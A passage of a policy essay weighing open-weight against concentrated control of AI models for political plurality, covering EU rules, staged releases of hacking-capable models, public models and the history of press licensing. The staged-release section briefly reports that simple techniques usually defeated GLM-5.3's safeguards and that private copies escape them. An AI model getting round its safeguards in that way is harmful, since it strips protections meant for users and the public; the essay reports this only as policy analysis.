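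Privacy doesn't make a model's answers reliable. HRF itself has pointed out the risk of depending on models from companies under authoritarian rule, and many of the best open models are Chinese. An Iranian dissident can use a private copy of one without being reported to Beijing, but a dissident from Hong Kong would have reason to distrust its account of the Tiananmen protests. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europeans would exchange one dependency for another if they adopted Chinese models uncritically.

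The greatest difficulty with open access is that having no provider to watch users or keep a log protects everyone, from a dissident planning a protest to a propagandist inventing a hundred thousand fake citizens. A supporter of open access has to accept some propaganda in return for protecting dissidents, and how much is too much depends on facts about propaganda that Gladstein doesn't discuss.

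### Competition between providers

A provider has less freedom to mislead people who can easily leave. Open weights make leaving easier, since many companies can host the same model. Open models are also nearly good enough to be a real alternative to closed ones. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60 percent of the price. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that companies with a better product should persuade customers to pay for it rather than ask the government to shut open models out of the American market.

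But competition is a more reliable way to get plurality than honesty, because companies compete on what customers notice. Customers can see that a chatbot is slow or expensive, but they rarely see what it has left out. Rivals have a motive to find and publicise such omissions, which helps. Some customers, however, will prefer a model that agrees with them, and some company will sell them one.

Plurality is worth having anyway, because people can build things that no large provider would find worth selling. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital rights group Access Now also uses concrete projects in *Openness in AI development* to argue that openness can give people more agency over AI and support technology in the public interest.

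### The letter of July 2026

The best-known appeal for open weights in 2026 was Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that came mostly from companies. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that it was clearly meant to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds. According to Mozilla, the government had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

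Much of the letter is about innovation, prices and American leadership, and it doesn't mention news or elections. Its argument about control is brief. The signers write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a small number of them creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They cite no case of a closed model failing undetected. They rely on the history of open-source software, where many programmers can find and fix one another's mistakes. That comparison makes the case for open weights look stronger than it is, because programmers can't read weights as easily as source code. The signers acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

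Because companies kept joining, reports differ on whether OpenAI signed. The first version had 25 signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. That same day, Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and had the most to gain from a crackdown. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signers, including OpenAI. The latest list, on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

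Most signers stood to gain. Shepard (2026) observed in *Fortune* that wider adoption of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, described several others' interests. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI but didn't want to depend on a single closed supplier. Meta could use free models to undercut its rivals' subscriptions. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that need other companies' models because they can't afford to train large ones.

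OpenAI's signature looks more like an endorsement against its own interest, but signing committed the company to little. The signers ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and pay for shared resources, and the letter doesn't oblige any signer to publish a model.

### People who never leave the default

Open weights may change little if most people keep using whichever chatbot is most familiar or comes with their phone. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, says in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that open-source AI offers "rhetorical reassurance" about concentration but can't deliver what its supporters promise. A study excerpted by The Living Library found that openness allows some oversight and experimentation, but doesn't by itself change the concentration of power. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power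 Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) similarly argues that two of the industry's open letters point to the same future, though they seem to contradict each other.

These critics are right that making a model available for download doesn't create a public service. Somebody has to pay for the computers, attract users and keep the model up to date. The site that hosts the download may not be independent either. Gladstein, who praises Nvidia for supporting open models, mentions that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, where many people get them.

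One reply is that the few people who compare models can protect the many who use only one. If five models mention a minister's scandal and the most popular chatbot doesn't, a reporter who compares them has a reason to investigate the omission, and the chatbot's users may hear about the omission without trying another model. This depends on reporters making the comparison and on people believing them.

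Citizens also don't have to run models themselves. A newspaper, university or public broadcaster could host one and answer to a different owner from OpenAI's. Konwinski wants something larger, a research commons with public and philanthropic money, powerful computers and access to the best models. He says the answer to concentration is not "openness at all costs", and he doesn't expect even a well-funded commons to match the budgets of the largest labs.

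An alternative that few people use can also restrain a provider, as long as the provider's users could switch to it if the provider began to abuse its position. The alternative would need enough computing capacity to handle a sudden rush of new users. Moonshot had its own model and plenty of warning, but it ran short of capacity within three days.

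## Positions between the two

A country could use any or all of four measures to restrain both careless users and powerful companies. The government could leave the strongest models with a few providers but impose public duties on those providers. Developers could release models in stages, starting with selected users. Taxpayers could fund open models alongside the private ones. Regulators could limit any provider's share of the public's attention or make it easy for users to leave.

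### Public duties for private providers

Public duties would leave a provider in control of its models, filters and accounts but limit how it could use them. The law could, for example, make the provider publish its rules for handling political questions. If one rule was to describe every party's tax plan at similar length, with the main criticisms of each, an outside auditor could ask about each party thousands of times, in different wording, and report where the answers broke the rule. A duty to serve all lawful users would stop the provider from closing a journalist's account because a minister disliked her, but would still let it ban whoever ordered 40,000 letters from invented nurses.

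This approach is attractive because it keeps the screening and tracing that hosted models allow while letting outsiders check answers that are otherwise private. An auditor can compare the provider's answers with its published rule, so nobody has to trust the provider's good intentions.

Somebody has to decide what a fair rule is, which is difficult. Covering every party at similar length may be unfair when one party has only 2 percent of the vote, or when one of the tax plans depends on a false figure. Regulators had the same trouble applying the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters to cover opposing views, and the BBC's duty of impartiality. Officials may also abuse the power to enforce balance. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, warn that rules about content can expose AI companies to more government pressure, and point out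 that the European Commission, a political body, oversees much of the enforcement in the European Union.

### What European law says about slanted answers

The EU already imposes some public duties, but Kuenzler and Schmid argue that its legislators designed none of them to address the possibility that AI models might change people's political opinions. When the rules reduce slant, they usually do so as a by-product of some other aim.

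The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and give information about the model to companies that build on it. If a model poses a "systemic risk" because it is very capable or very widely used, the developer must also test it, assess the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and general enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. A developer could meet the documentation duties without changing any slanted answers. The duty to assess risks might cover slant, but the developer does most of that assessment itself.

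The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, whose developers must examine their training data for bias and arrange human oversight. Its high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. However, the EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay the rules for that list until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Even then, a company could argue that the rules don't cover its chatbot because it is intended to answer questions, not to influence votes.

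Some other provisions took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, the amendments restrict non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. From the same date, providers whose systems were on the market before August must mark the systems' output as artificial. Readers can learn from the mark that a machine wrote a text, but not whether the text omits important information.

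The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, addresses the problem more directly. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to, among other things, elections and fundamental rights, and paying for independent audits.

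Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Act lists harm to media pluralism as a separate risk. They conclude that OpenAI should examine how its choice of sources affects publishers. Researchers vetted by the authorities will be able to request internal data, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already doing to find out whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. OpenAI will also have to publish a register of the advertisements it has begun to sell inside ChatGPT in Europe.

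The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many answers come straight from the model without any search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has yet to settle this. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, and since conversations with ChatGPT are private, that right will probably be less useful than it is on a social network. An auditor could also criticise OpenAI for failing to study political slant, but the Act does not define how much slant is too much.

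European competition law regulates content even less. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest digital companies, which it calls "gatekeepers", to favour their own services over competitors'. It covers search engines but doesn't list generative AI. The Commission has not made ChatGPT a gatekeeper, though Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer think the idea far-fetched. If it did, rivals could compete more easily, but OpenAI would not have to change how ChatGPT answers political questions.

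None of the three laws requires a provider to publish the instructions its model follows on political questions, and none guarantees service to every lawful user.

### Staged release: Mythos and GLM-5.3

In a staged release, early users look for dangers and prepare for them while the developer can still change its plans. Anthropic and Z.ai both tried this in 2026 with models that were good at hacking, but they intended their releases to end very differently.

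On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, many in fields such as power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The best argument for letting a few organisations go first is that repairing such software protects all of those people, including the ones who will never use Mythos.

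Even with the head start, repairs lagged behind discoveries. By June the partners had found so many serious flaws that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, but its scheme had reached about 200.

Anthropic, too, could delay only its own model. In June it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. About ten weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which in Z.ai's own tests was marginally better than the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 was clearly worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54 percent on ExploitBench against 78 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore seems to have overestimated how long other companies would take to catch up at finding flaws, but less so at building attacks.

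Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could decide on the next stage later, and it chose a lasting division of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, and by default Anthropic retains their data for 30 days to monitor safety.

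Because Anthropic kept the weights, the government could also make it cut off access. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. This power would be useful if Mythos turned out to be dangerous, but the government could use it just as easily against a chatbot whose answers it disliked.

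Z.ai's delay was much shorter and ended in publication. On 14 August it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected partners would have access in the meantime, and only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, as saying he believed no Chinese lab had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Z.ai presented its plan as a challenge to Anthropic's, because small security teams and volunteer programmers would eventually get the model as well.

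Two weeks gave Z.ai a last chance to cancel and gave partners time to fix some of the flaws the model found. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by Z.ai's count, its GLM models had discovered more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But Glasswing's partners were still struggling with their repairs after two months, so two weeks can't have been long enough for most of the fixes.

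The delay could do even less for the safeguards. Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, but none of this binds someone with a private copy. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model. In Anthropic's September tests, simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards, which suggests that the extra fortnight hadn't changed this.

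The model spread quickly after publication. Its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, recorded 410,074 downloads in a month, three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. One company may download a model many times, so the download figure isn't a count of users. The licence lets people alter and redistribute the model, and noze's *GLM-5.3* found only one added condition, for businesses that host models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue.

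Staged release is harder to justify for a medium of communication than for security, because it is unclear who should get access first. The organisation that maintains a browser has an obvious claim to see the browser's flaws early, but nobody has a similar claim to early use of a model that writes more persuasively. A ministry, an opposition party and a newspaper would each resent the others' head start, and the developer would decide who got it. A trial period could be useful for finding slant, since the developer can still correct every copy, but the partners in these two schemes were looking for software flaws.

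### Corporate power on both sides

Anthropic and Z.ai disagreed about who should eventually have the model, but each decided for itself whom to trust and how long everyone else would wait. This supports Scott's objection that the dispute between "open" and "safe" companies leaves corporate power unchanged.

Scott cites two letters as evidence. Four days after the open-weights letter of July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development of the most advanced models. It drew more than 1,300 signatures. Scott argues that the open-weights letter would spread the industry's models further through the economy and public life, while the employees' letter could make the few companies that build the strongest models indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

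Scott is more convincing about who builds models than about who controls their output. Z.ai doesn't control the output of other people's copies of GLM-5.3, but those people depend on Z.ai or another company choosing to publish the next model. Public duties have a related weakness, since regulators who depend on the companies for technical knowledge may adopt rules that suit the companies.

### Publicly funded open models

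A public body could pay for a model, publish its weights and training data, and perhaps run a chatbot too. Researchers could examine the texts the model learned from, which they can't do with most open models. Newspapers and schools could adapt it without depending on a company's future decisions, and anyone could compare its answers with those of commercial chatbots. The model would be useful in these ways even if few people made it their main source.

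In *Is Another AI Possible?*, Rahman sets out several ways to organise AI for the public, including regulating computing infrastructure as a public utility and forming cooperatives whose members control their own data. His example of public provision is Chattanooga, Tennessee, which runs its own affordable high-speed internet network. He takes this as a sign that public AI could grow in small steps, without covering everything from chips to chatbots.

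Money is a serious obstacle. By Rahman's figures, private companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, about twenty times the $5.3 billion of public spending. If a new version of a leading model costs billions, as Konwinski estimates, the entire public sum would have paid for very few. A model also falls behind within months, whereas a city can use a broadband cable for decades. A smaller public model might still be good enough to explain a pension reform, even if nobody would choose it for programming.

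Public funding also creates a risk that a government will train the national model to favor the government. Publishing the weights and training data reduces this risk, because opponents can test the model and release a corrected version. It helps less if every school uses the ministry's own chatbot, which has its own system prompt.

### Donahue on public control

Some people would have citizens make the decisions instead of ministers. Sean Donahue argues against this in *Why Platforms Shouldn't be Publicly Controlled*, although he accepts that private control of digital platforms harms the public. He starts from the modest rule that people should not use words in a way that makes others reasonably feel manipulated or deceived. Promising "public control" and delivering control by officials would break this rule, so he takes the phrase literally. The public controls a platform if it is however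 the public prefers it to be, just as Elon Musk controls one if it is however he prefers it to be.

Donahue then asks what it would take for this to work well. Most people would decide without informing themselves, since one voice among millions hardly matters, so a small group would have to decide for them. Its members would need training because the questions are technical. Somebody would have to select them carefully, in case their interests differed from the public's, and regulate what they could contribute, in case some had bad intentions. They would also need protection from lobbying, much as jurors do. He says a few trained, selected and supervised citizens would then control the platform, and calling this public control is misleading.

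Donahue's argument is a sound warning about the name, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is bad. He allows that such a group "may act in the public's interests". People don't feel deceived by a jury just because its twelve members aren't the whole public. A country could call its group a citizens' panel, explain how it chose the members, and still prefer the panel's decisions about a public model to those of a minister or Musk.

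Kuenzler and Schmid, who were not answering Donahue, suggest a way to avoid appointing anyone to speak for the public. They want to combine competition between AI systems with what they call self-governance, in which users help decide how developers collect data, train models and judge the results. In the simplest version, users would set some of the rules for the answers they get. This changes the first step of Donahue's argument. A citizen who votes on a platform's rules has almost no effect on the result, but if she chooses the settings of her own chatbot, she gets what she chose and has a reason to think about it. She may still fail to notice a slant in the answers, though, or choose one she likes.

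### Share limits and easy switching

Regulators could also prevent any single provider from becoming too important. Many democracies have long limited how many newspapers or stations one owner may have. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, the economist Andrea Prat explains that these limits no longer work well because they apply to particular media and so miss new ones. Prat adds that ordinary competition law can't replace them because competition authorities mainly ask whether a merger would raise prices. A newspaper and a news channel can merge without affecting prices, even though the public loses an independent source.

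Prat proposes to measure attention instead. For each person, divide the time spent on one source of news by the time spent on all sources, then take the average across the population:

attention share of a source = average of (time on that source ÷ time on all sources)

In his example, a country has 20 million citizens. Ten million watch an hour of news a week on channel 1 and use no other source. Five million watch an hour on channel 2 and spend an hour with a newspaper, and another five million divide four hours equally between channel 2 and three other sources. Both channels have ten million viewers, so ratings make them look equally powerful. But channel 1 has an attention share of 50 percent and channel 2 has about 19 percent, because channel 2's viewers also use other sources.

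The same calculation would distinguish a chatbot whose users consult little else from one whose users also read three newspapers. It would be hard to do, because people ask chatbots about homework and recipes as well as politics, and only the provider has the chat logs. Prat also finds that poorer and less educated people tend to rely on fewer sources, so a moderate national average could hide a group that depends almost entirely on one chatbot.

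A limit on a provider's share of the country's attention is easiest to enforce when two companies want to merge, because the authorities can block the merger. But OpenAI got its audience mostly by attracting users, and a strict limit would force it to turn some of them away. A government could instead require outside audits of any provider whose share exceeds, say, 20 percent.

Rules that make switching easy avoid this problem. Such rules could require phone makers to offer a choice of chatbots when somebody sets up a new phone, and require providers to let users take their saved conversations to a rival. Kuenzler and Schmid expect competition to help most when several models are about equally accurate overall but lean in different directions, so that no single lean dominates public debate. The main weakness is that a propagandist banned by one provider could move to another as easily as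 a dissatisfied reader. Providers could make this harder by sharing information about the people they ban, but then a journalist whom one of them banned unfairly might find every other service closed to her.

The table compares these positions with concentrated control and open access. Staged release has two rows because the comparison depends heavily on whether the developer eventually publishes the weights.

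| Position | Who may build | Who may use | Who decides what is said | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated control | A few companies | Anyone the provider accepts | The provider | The provider |
| Public duties | A few companies | Every lawful user | The provider, within published rules | The provider, under pressure from auditors and regulators |
| Staged release, weights kept | Any developer that can afford it | Selected users first, then others on the developer's terms | The developer | The developer, at any time |
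| Staged release, weights published later | Any developer that can afford it | Selected users first, then anyone with the hardware | The developer at first, then whoever runs a copy | The developer until publication, then each operator for its own copy |
| Public open models alongside private ones | Public bodies and companies | Anyone, for the public models | The public body in its own service, companies in theirs, and whoever runs a copy | The public body, or anyone who retrains a copy |
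| Share limits and easy switching | Any developer that can afford it | Anyone, unless a provider has reached its limit | Several competing providers | Each provider, with users free to leave |
| Open access | Any developer that can afford it | Anyone with the hardware or a willing host | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone, but only in their own copy |

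## What licensing the printing press achieved

For most of the period from 1557 to 1695, English governments tried to restrict printing to a few known printers. They limited who could own a press and, with growing strictness, made printers get permission before publishing. Like today's AI providers, the printers who benefited owned the machinery, knew the trade better than any official did, and gained whenever the government shut out competitors.

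### The bargain between the Crown and the Stationers

In 1557 Queen Mary gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. From then on, only its members and people with royal permission could print in England. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it. Because Mary complained in the charter about seditious and heretical books, historians have often said that the Crown gave the guild a monopoly in return for watching the presses.

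The legal historian Ronan Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts that the exchange was so straightforward at first. The guild had been asking for a charter since 1542. Elizabeth confirmed it in 1559 almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, although she had just returned England to Protestantism. Licensing was also rare. Only about fifty of the roughly 1,600 entries in the Company's register between 1557 and 1571 recorded an official licence. When Tudor governments seriously feared a book, they relied on proclamations and treason laws.

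The Stationers offered the bargain openly in 1586, when their monopoly was under attack. London had nearly 200 printers in 1577, but ten or fewer stationers held royal privileges for the best-selling books, such as Bibles, almanacs and school grammars. John Wolfe, who led the excluded printers, went to prison after insisting that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the queen commanded. He later "acknowledged his error", and the Stationers admitted him and gave him a share in the privilege for the children's ABC.

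In May 1586, stationers who held printing privileges warned the queen's council that heresy and treason would spread if everyone could print, "whereas if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (Deazley, 2008) identifies this as the first time they had presented themselves as guardians of the press. Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a royal court, confined presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge, blocked new ones until the number of printers fell, and ordered that the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London see every book before it was printed.

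Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the controls collapsed. Trained printers who had worked for wages opened their own shops and reprinted the Company's titles. In April 1643 the Stationers petitioned Parliament, by then at war with the king, arguing that nobody could police the presses as well as they could. According to Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643*, the petition probably persuaded Parliament to pass the Licensing Order two months later. Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica*. In 1655 Oliver Cromwell suppressed all newsbooks except those he or his council licensed, and only two titles survived, according to Gale, a publisher of historical newspaper archives.

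Mary used control of the press to defend Catholicism, Elizabeth to defend Protestantism, Parliament to fight the king, and Cromwell to protect his own rule. Each inherited much of the system. Anyone who supports concentrated control of AI because they trust the people now in charge has to consider who might inherit the controls.

### The Act of 1662

After the monarchy returned, Charles II told the Commons that "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the rebellion against his father. Parliament's Licensing of the Press Act 1662 limited the number of master printers to twenty, not counting those of the king and the universities, and limited most of them to two presses each. Each printer had to give a £300 bond that he would print nothing unlicensed. Carpenters and smiths had to tell the Stationers' Company before making a press or its ironwork, and importers had to bring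 books in through London unless a bishop gave special permission.

Senior judges licensed law books, the secretaries of state licensed books on history and politics, and bishops or university chancellors licensed nearly everything else, including medicine and philosophy. The licenser certified that a book contained nothing against Christianity, the Church of England, the government or good manners. He also kept a copy so that nobody could change the text afterwards.

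The Crown didn't fully trust the Stationers. Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, complained that the Act relied on them "to Prosecute their own Agents, and to Punish Themselves", since they profited from many of the books they were supposed to suppress. L'Estrange had a conflict of interest too, because he policed other people's printing while holding the exclusive right to publish short news reports, which the Crown had given him as a reward (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*).

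### Secret and foreign presses

Parliament admitted in *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, the Licensing Order of 1643, that its earlier orders had "taken little or no effect" because so many people had set up private presses "in corners". In 1662 it blamed much of the secret printing on unemployed journeymen. But a limit of twenty master printers was likely to leave more journeymen without work, and they were the people best able to run a secret press. Parliament responded by requiring any master who had no journeyman to hire one who asked for work, even if the master didn't need the help.

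Printers could also work abroad. Mary complained in 1558 about heretical books arriving from foreign countries, and in 1662 Parliament banned all imports of books in English. Catholic censors had the same difficulty. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* describes how forbidden books went underground or came from presses the censors couldn't reach.

Nobody knows how much illegal printing there was. Printers left their names off about a quarter of all known books and pamphlets from the mid-1400s through the 1700s, according to *Contrastive Attention Networks for Attribution of Early Modern Print* (2023), a paper on identifying printers from their damaged type. But the figure doesn't measure how much anonymous printing licensing caused, because printers also hid their names to pirate other people's books, not only to avoid censors, and the period continues long after English licensing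 ended.

Historians have become more doubtful about the licensers' power. McElligott writes in *The Theory and Practice of Censorship* (2023) that until fairly recently most historians thought English control was strict enough to compare with that of a modern totalitarian state. Robertson emphasises the gaps and loopholes in that control in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*. The records partly support this doubt. In the 1560s only 3 percent of entries in the Stationers' register recorded church approval, though the share reached 42 percent in the 1580s. Stationers seem to have sought approval mainly for religious, political and foreign works.

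Licensing that is only partly enforced can still suppress a great deal, as Cromwell did with newsbooks. A newsbook had to appear every week and its customers had to know where to buy it, so officials could find it too, whereas a pamphleteer could print once and move the press. Hosted chatbots resemble newsbooks because a company has to keep the service running and let the public find it. An open-weight model is more like a pamphlet, except that everyone who downloads it can make perfect copies at almost no cost.

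### Eighteen reasons for letting the Act lapse

The Act lapsed in 1679, and Parliament revived it in 1685. In early 1695 a committee recommended renewing it again, but the House of Commons refused. The Lords put the renewal back into the bill. On 17 April the Commons agreed on eighteen reasons for rejecting it, and the Lords gave way the next day.

Most of the reasons concerned trade and bad administration. The Stationers had a monopoly on most classical authors, charged extravagant prices for incorrect editions and kept better foreign ones out. The Act set no limit on a licenser's fee. It also set no deadline for inspecting imported books, so an importer could go bankrupt while his stock sat at the customs house, where wet books might "rot and perish". A customs officer could lose his job for opening a package of books before the inspectors arrived, although he couldn't know it contained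 books until he opened it. The members also objected to a clause that let one man, John Streater, print as if the Act had never existed.

A few of the Commons' objections to the Act were about liberty. The Act let the king's messengers search houses by day or night. It also banned "offensive" books without defining the term. The Commons pointed to James II, the Catholic king whom England had replaced in 1688. The wording in their Journal is slightly garbled, but they evidently meant that under James the same ban could have covered books against Catholicism.

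The philosopher John Locke influenced the list through his friend Edward Clarke, the member who presented it. In a memorandum of 1694, Locke mentioned the liberty to print but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". Clarke told Locke that the Commons objected partly on procedural grounds, because the Lords had no right to begin a bill that imposed fines.

Parliament could have corrected much of this with a fixed fee, a deadline and a definition of "offensive". The eighteen reasons are therefore better evidence against the Act of 1662 than against licensing in general. But any scheme that an industry helps to run would give its members chances to obstruct rivals or benefit themselves. The Stationers could delay a rival's imports by not turning up to inspect them, and could register other people's work as their own or their friends'. An AI law that relied on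 the largest providers to judge newcomers' models would give those providers similar opportunities.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats American licensing of AI models as prior restraint, but argues that it could be acceptable if the safety tests were content-neutral, meaning that they didn't depend on what a model says. The English licensers' job was to judge content, by a standard as vague as "offensive." A test of whether a model can build a cyberattack would avoid that problem, but a test of whether it spreads "harmful misinformation" would again require judging what it says.

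### Newspapers, copyright and libel after 1695

Several new London newspapers started within months of the lapse, and the first English daily, the *Daily Courant*, followed in 1702. The Stationers lost control of the trade and spent years lobbying for new protection.

The first copyright law, passed in 1710, gave authors, or whoever bought the rights from them, the sole right to print a new book for 14 years, and another 14 if the author was still alive. Books already in print got 21 years. Anyone could own these rights, which no longer depended on membership of the Stationers' guild. *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) argues that Parliament chiefly wanted to encourage people to write useful books. The law also meant that publishers no longer had to help with censorship in return for protection.

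The government still punished writers after publication. It could prosecute them for seditious libel, which meant bringing the authorities into contempt, and the truth of a statement was no defence. In 1703 Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory for a satirical pamphlet about the treatment of religious dissenters. Until 1792 judges usually decided whether a text was seditious, and juries decided little more than whether the accused had published it. From 1711 Parliament also taxed newspapers and pamphlets. A publisher who didn't pay the tax on a longer pamphlet also lost the copyright.

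Under licensing, a nervous official could stop a book by doing nothing. After licensing ended in 1695, a prosecutor had to find the writer and bring a case, and by then people had already read the text. England still didn't have a free press by later standards, but suppressing a book took more effort and attracted more attention.

### Cinar's lesson for AI

Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, uses this history to think about AI regulation. He covers England from the arrival of printing in the 1470s to the copyright law of 1710, relying mainly on other historians' work and occasionally on original documents.

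Cinar finds four patterns. Rulers supported printing until it threatened their interests. Rules grew out of dealings between interest groups, especially the alliance between the state and the Stationers. Once that alliance existed, it took an outside shock to correct its abuses. Who shaped the rules depended most on economic power. He concludes that people needed both money and a direct stake in the technology to influence regulation, and that involving more varied groups was crucial for preventing monopoly and censorship. In *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), a McGill press release, he compares the printers to "today's tech giants".

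The finding about money fits the Stationers well, and it also fits the companies that argued over open weights in 2026. Locke fits less easily. He was a scholar who bought books and stood to gain from better editions, but he had nothing like the Company's wealth. He did have a friend in Parliament, and several of his complaints reappear in the Commons' reasons.

Cinar's advice about varied groups is sensible, but a single country's history can't establish it. Outsiders had little part in making the rules for most of the period, so there is no English example of broad participation from the start to use as a comparison. He is careful not to offer prescriptions, says that AI works at a scale and speed with no historical parallel, and presents the history as a way to notice patterns. The history gives good reason to ask who wrote a proposed AI law and who would profit from it, but it can't show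 whether the law should restrict open weights.

### What Catholic censorship suppressed

In Catholic Europe the Church published indexes of forbidden books, and economists have tried to measure their effects. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, digitised the records of all the books the Church censored during the Counter-Reformation, its campaign against Protestantism, and compared them with printers' output and the growth of cities. The indexes covered more than Protestant theology, because the Church banned any author whose ideas it thought conflicted with Catholic doctrine.

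Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert found that censorship did what the Church most wanted, which was to reduce the printing of forbidden authors. It also slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. In a later summary (2022), they called censorship a "mixed blessing" for the Church, because it quelled dissent "at the cost of losing creative minds".

Economists who used these estimates to model Italian scholarship reached a similar conclusion. In their simulations, banning 19 percent of nonconformist books was enough to reduce nonconformists from 51 percent of authors in 1470–1550 to 24 percent in 1680–1750. They attribute about half of the resulting loss in scholars' output to the missing books and the rest to talented people moving into safer subjects.

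The effect on printing is more convincing than the effect on cities, since wars, plague and changing trade routes also made cities grow or shrink. Still, the result suggests that censorship can work even when some copies get through. The Church made forbidden subjects unattractive to printers and ambitious scholars, who then did much of the censoring themselves. AI providers could have a similar effect if most of them avoided the same subjects and students learned mainly from their models.

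### Witch-hunting manuals

The best evidence that open printing did serious harm comes from the European witch-hunts. Between 1450 and 1750, courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. People had believed in witches for centuries before without persecuting them on anything like this scale.

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) argue in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* that a new theory of witchcraft was the deciding factor in the witch hunt. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, writers used the press to spread a definition of witchcraft that combined harmful magic with devil worship. Judges who accepted this definition would see a village quarrel about a sick cow as part of a conspiracy against Christendom. The most famous witch-hunting manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum* of about 1486, also served as a legal handbook.

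Doten-Snitker and colleagues tested the argument by combining the dates and places of witch trials in Central European cities with the publication of witch-hunting treatises. They included other possible causes, such as climate, state strength, competition between churches and connections between cities. Cities began persecuting people for witchcraft after printers published the treatises, and trials in one city made trials in nearby cities more likely. The books' influence therefore seems to have spread partly by example, since a magistrate could read the theory and then watch a neighbouring court apply it.

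A study like this can't fully separate a book's effect from demand for it. Printers may have reissued the manuals because officials in the region were already worried about witches. The controls for climate and politics make it less likely that this explains everything, and the gap between the old belief and the new persecution also points to the theory. But it would be wrong to blame the press for all 45,000 deaths, because courts also copied one another.

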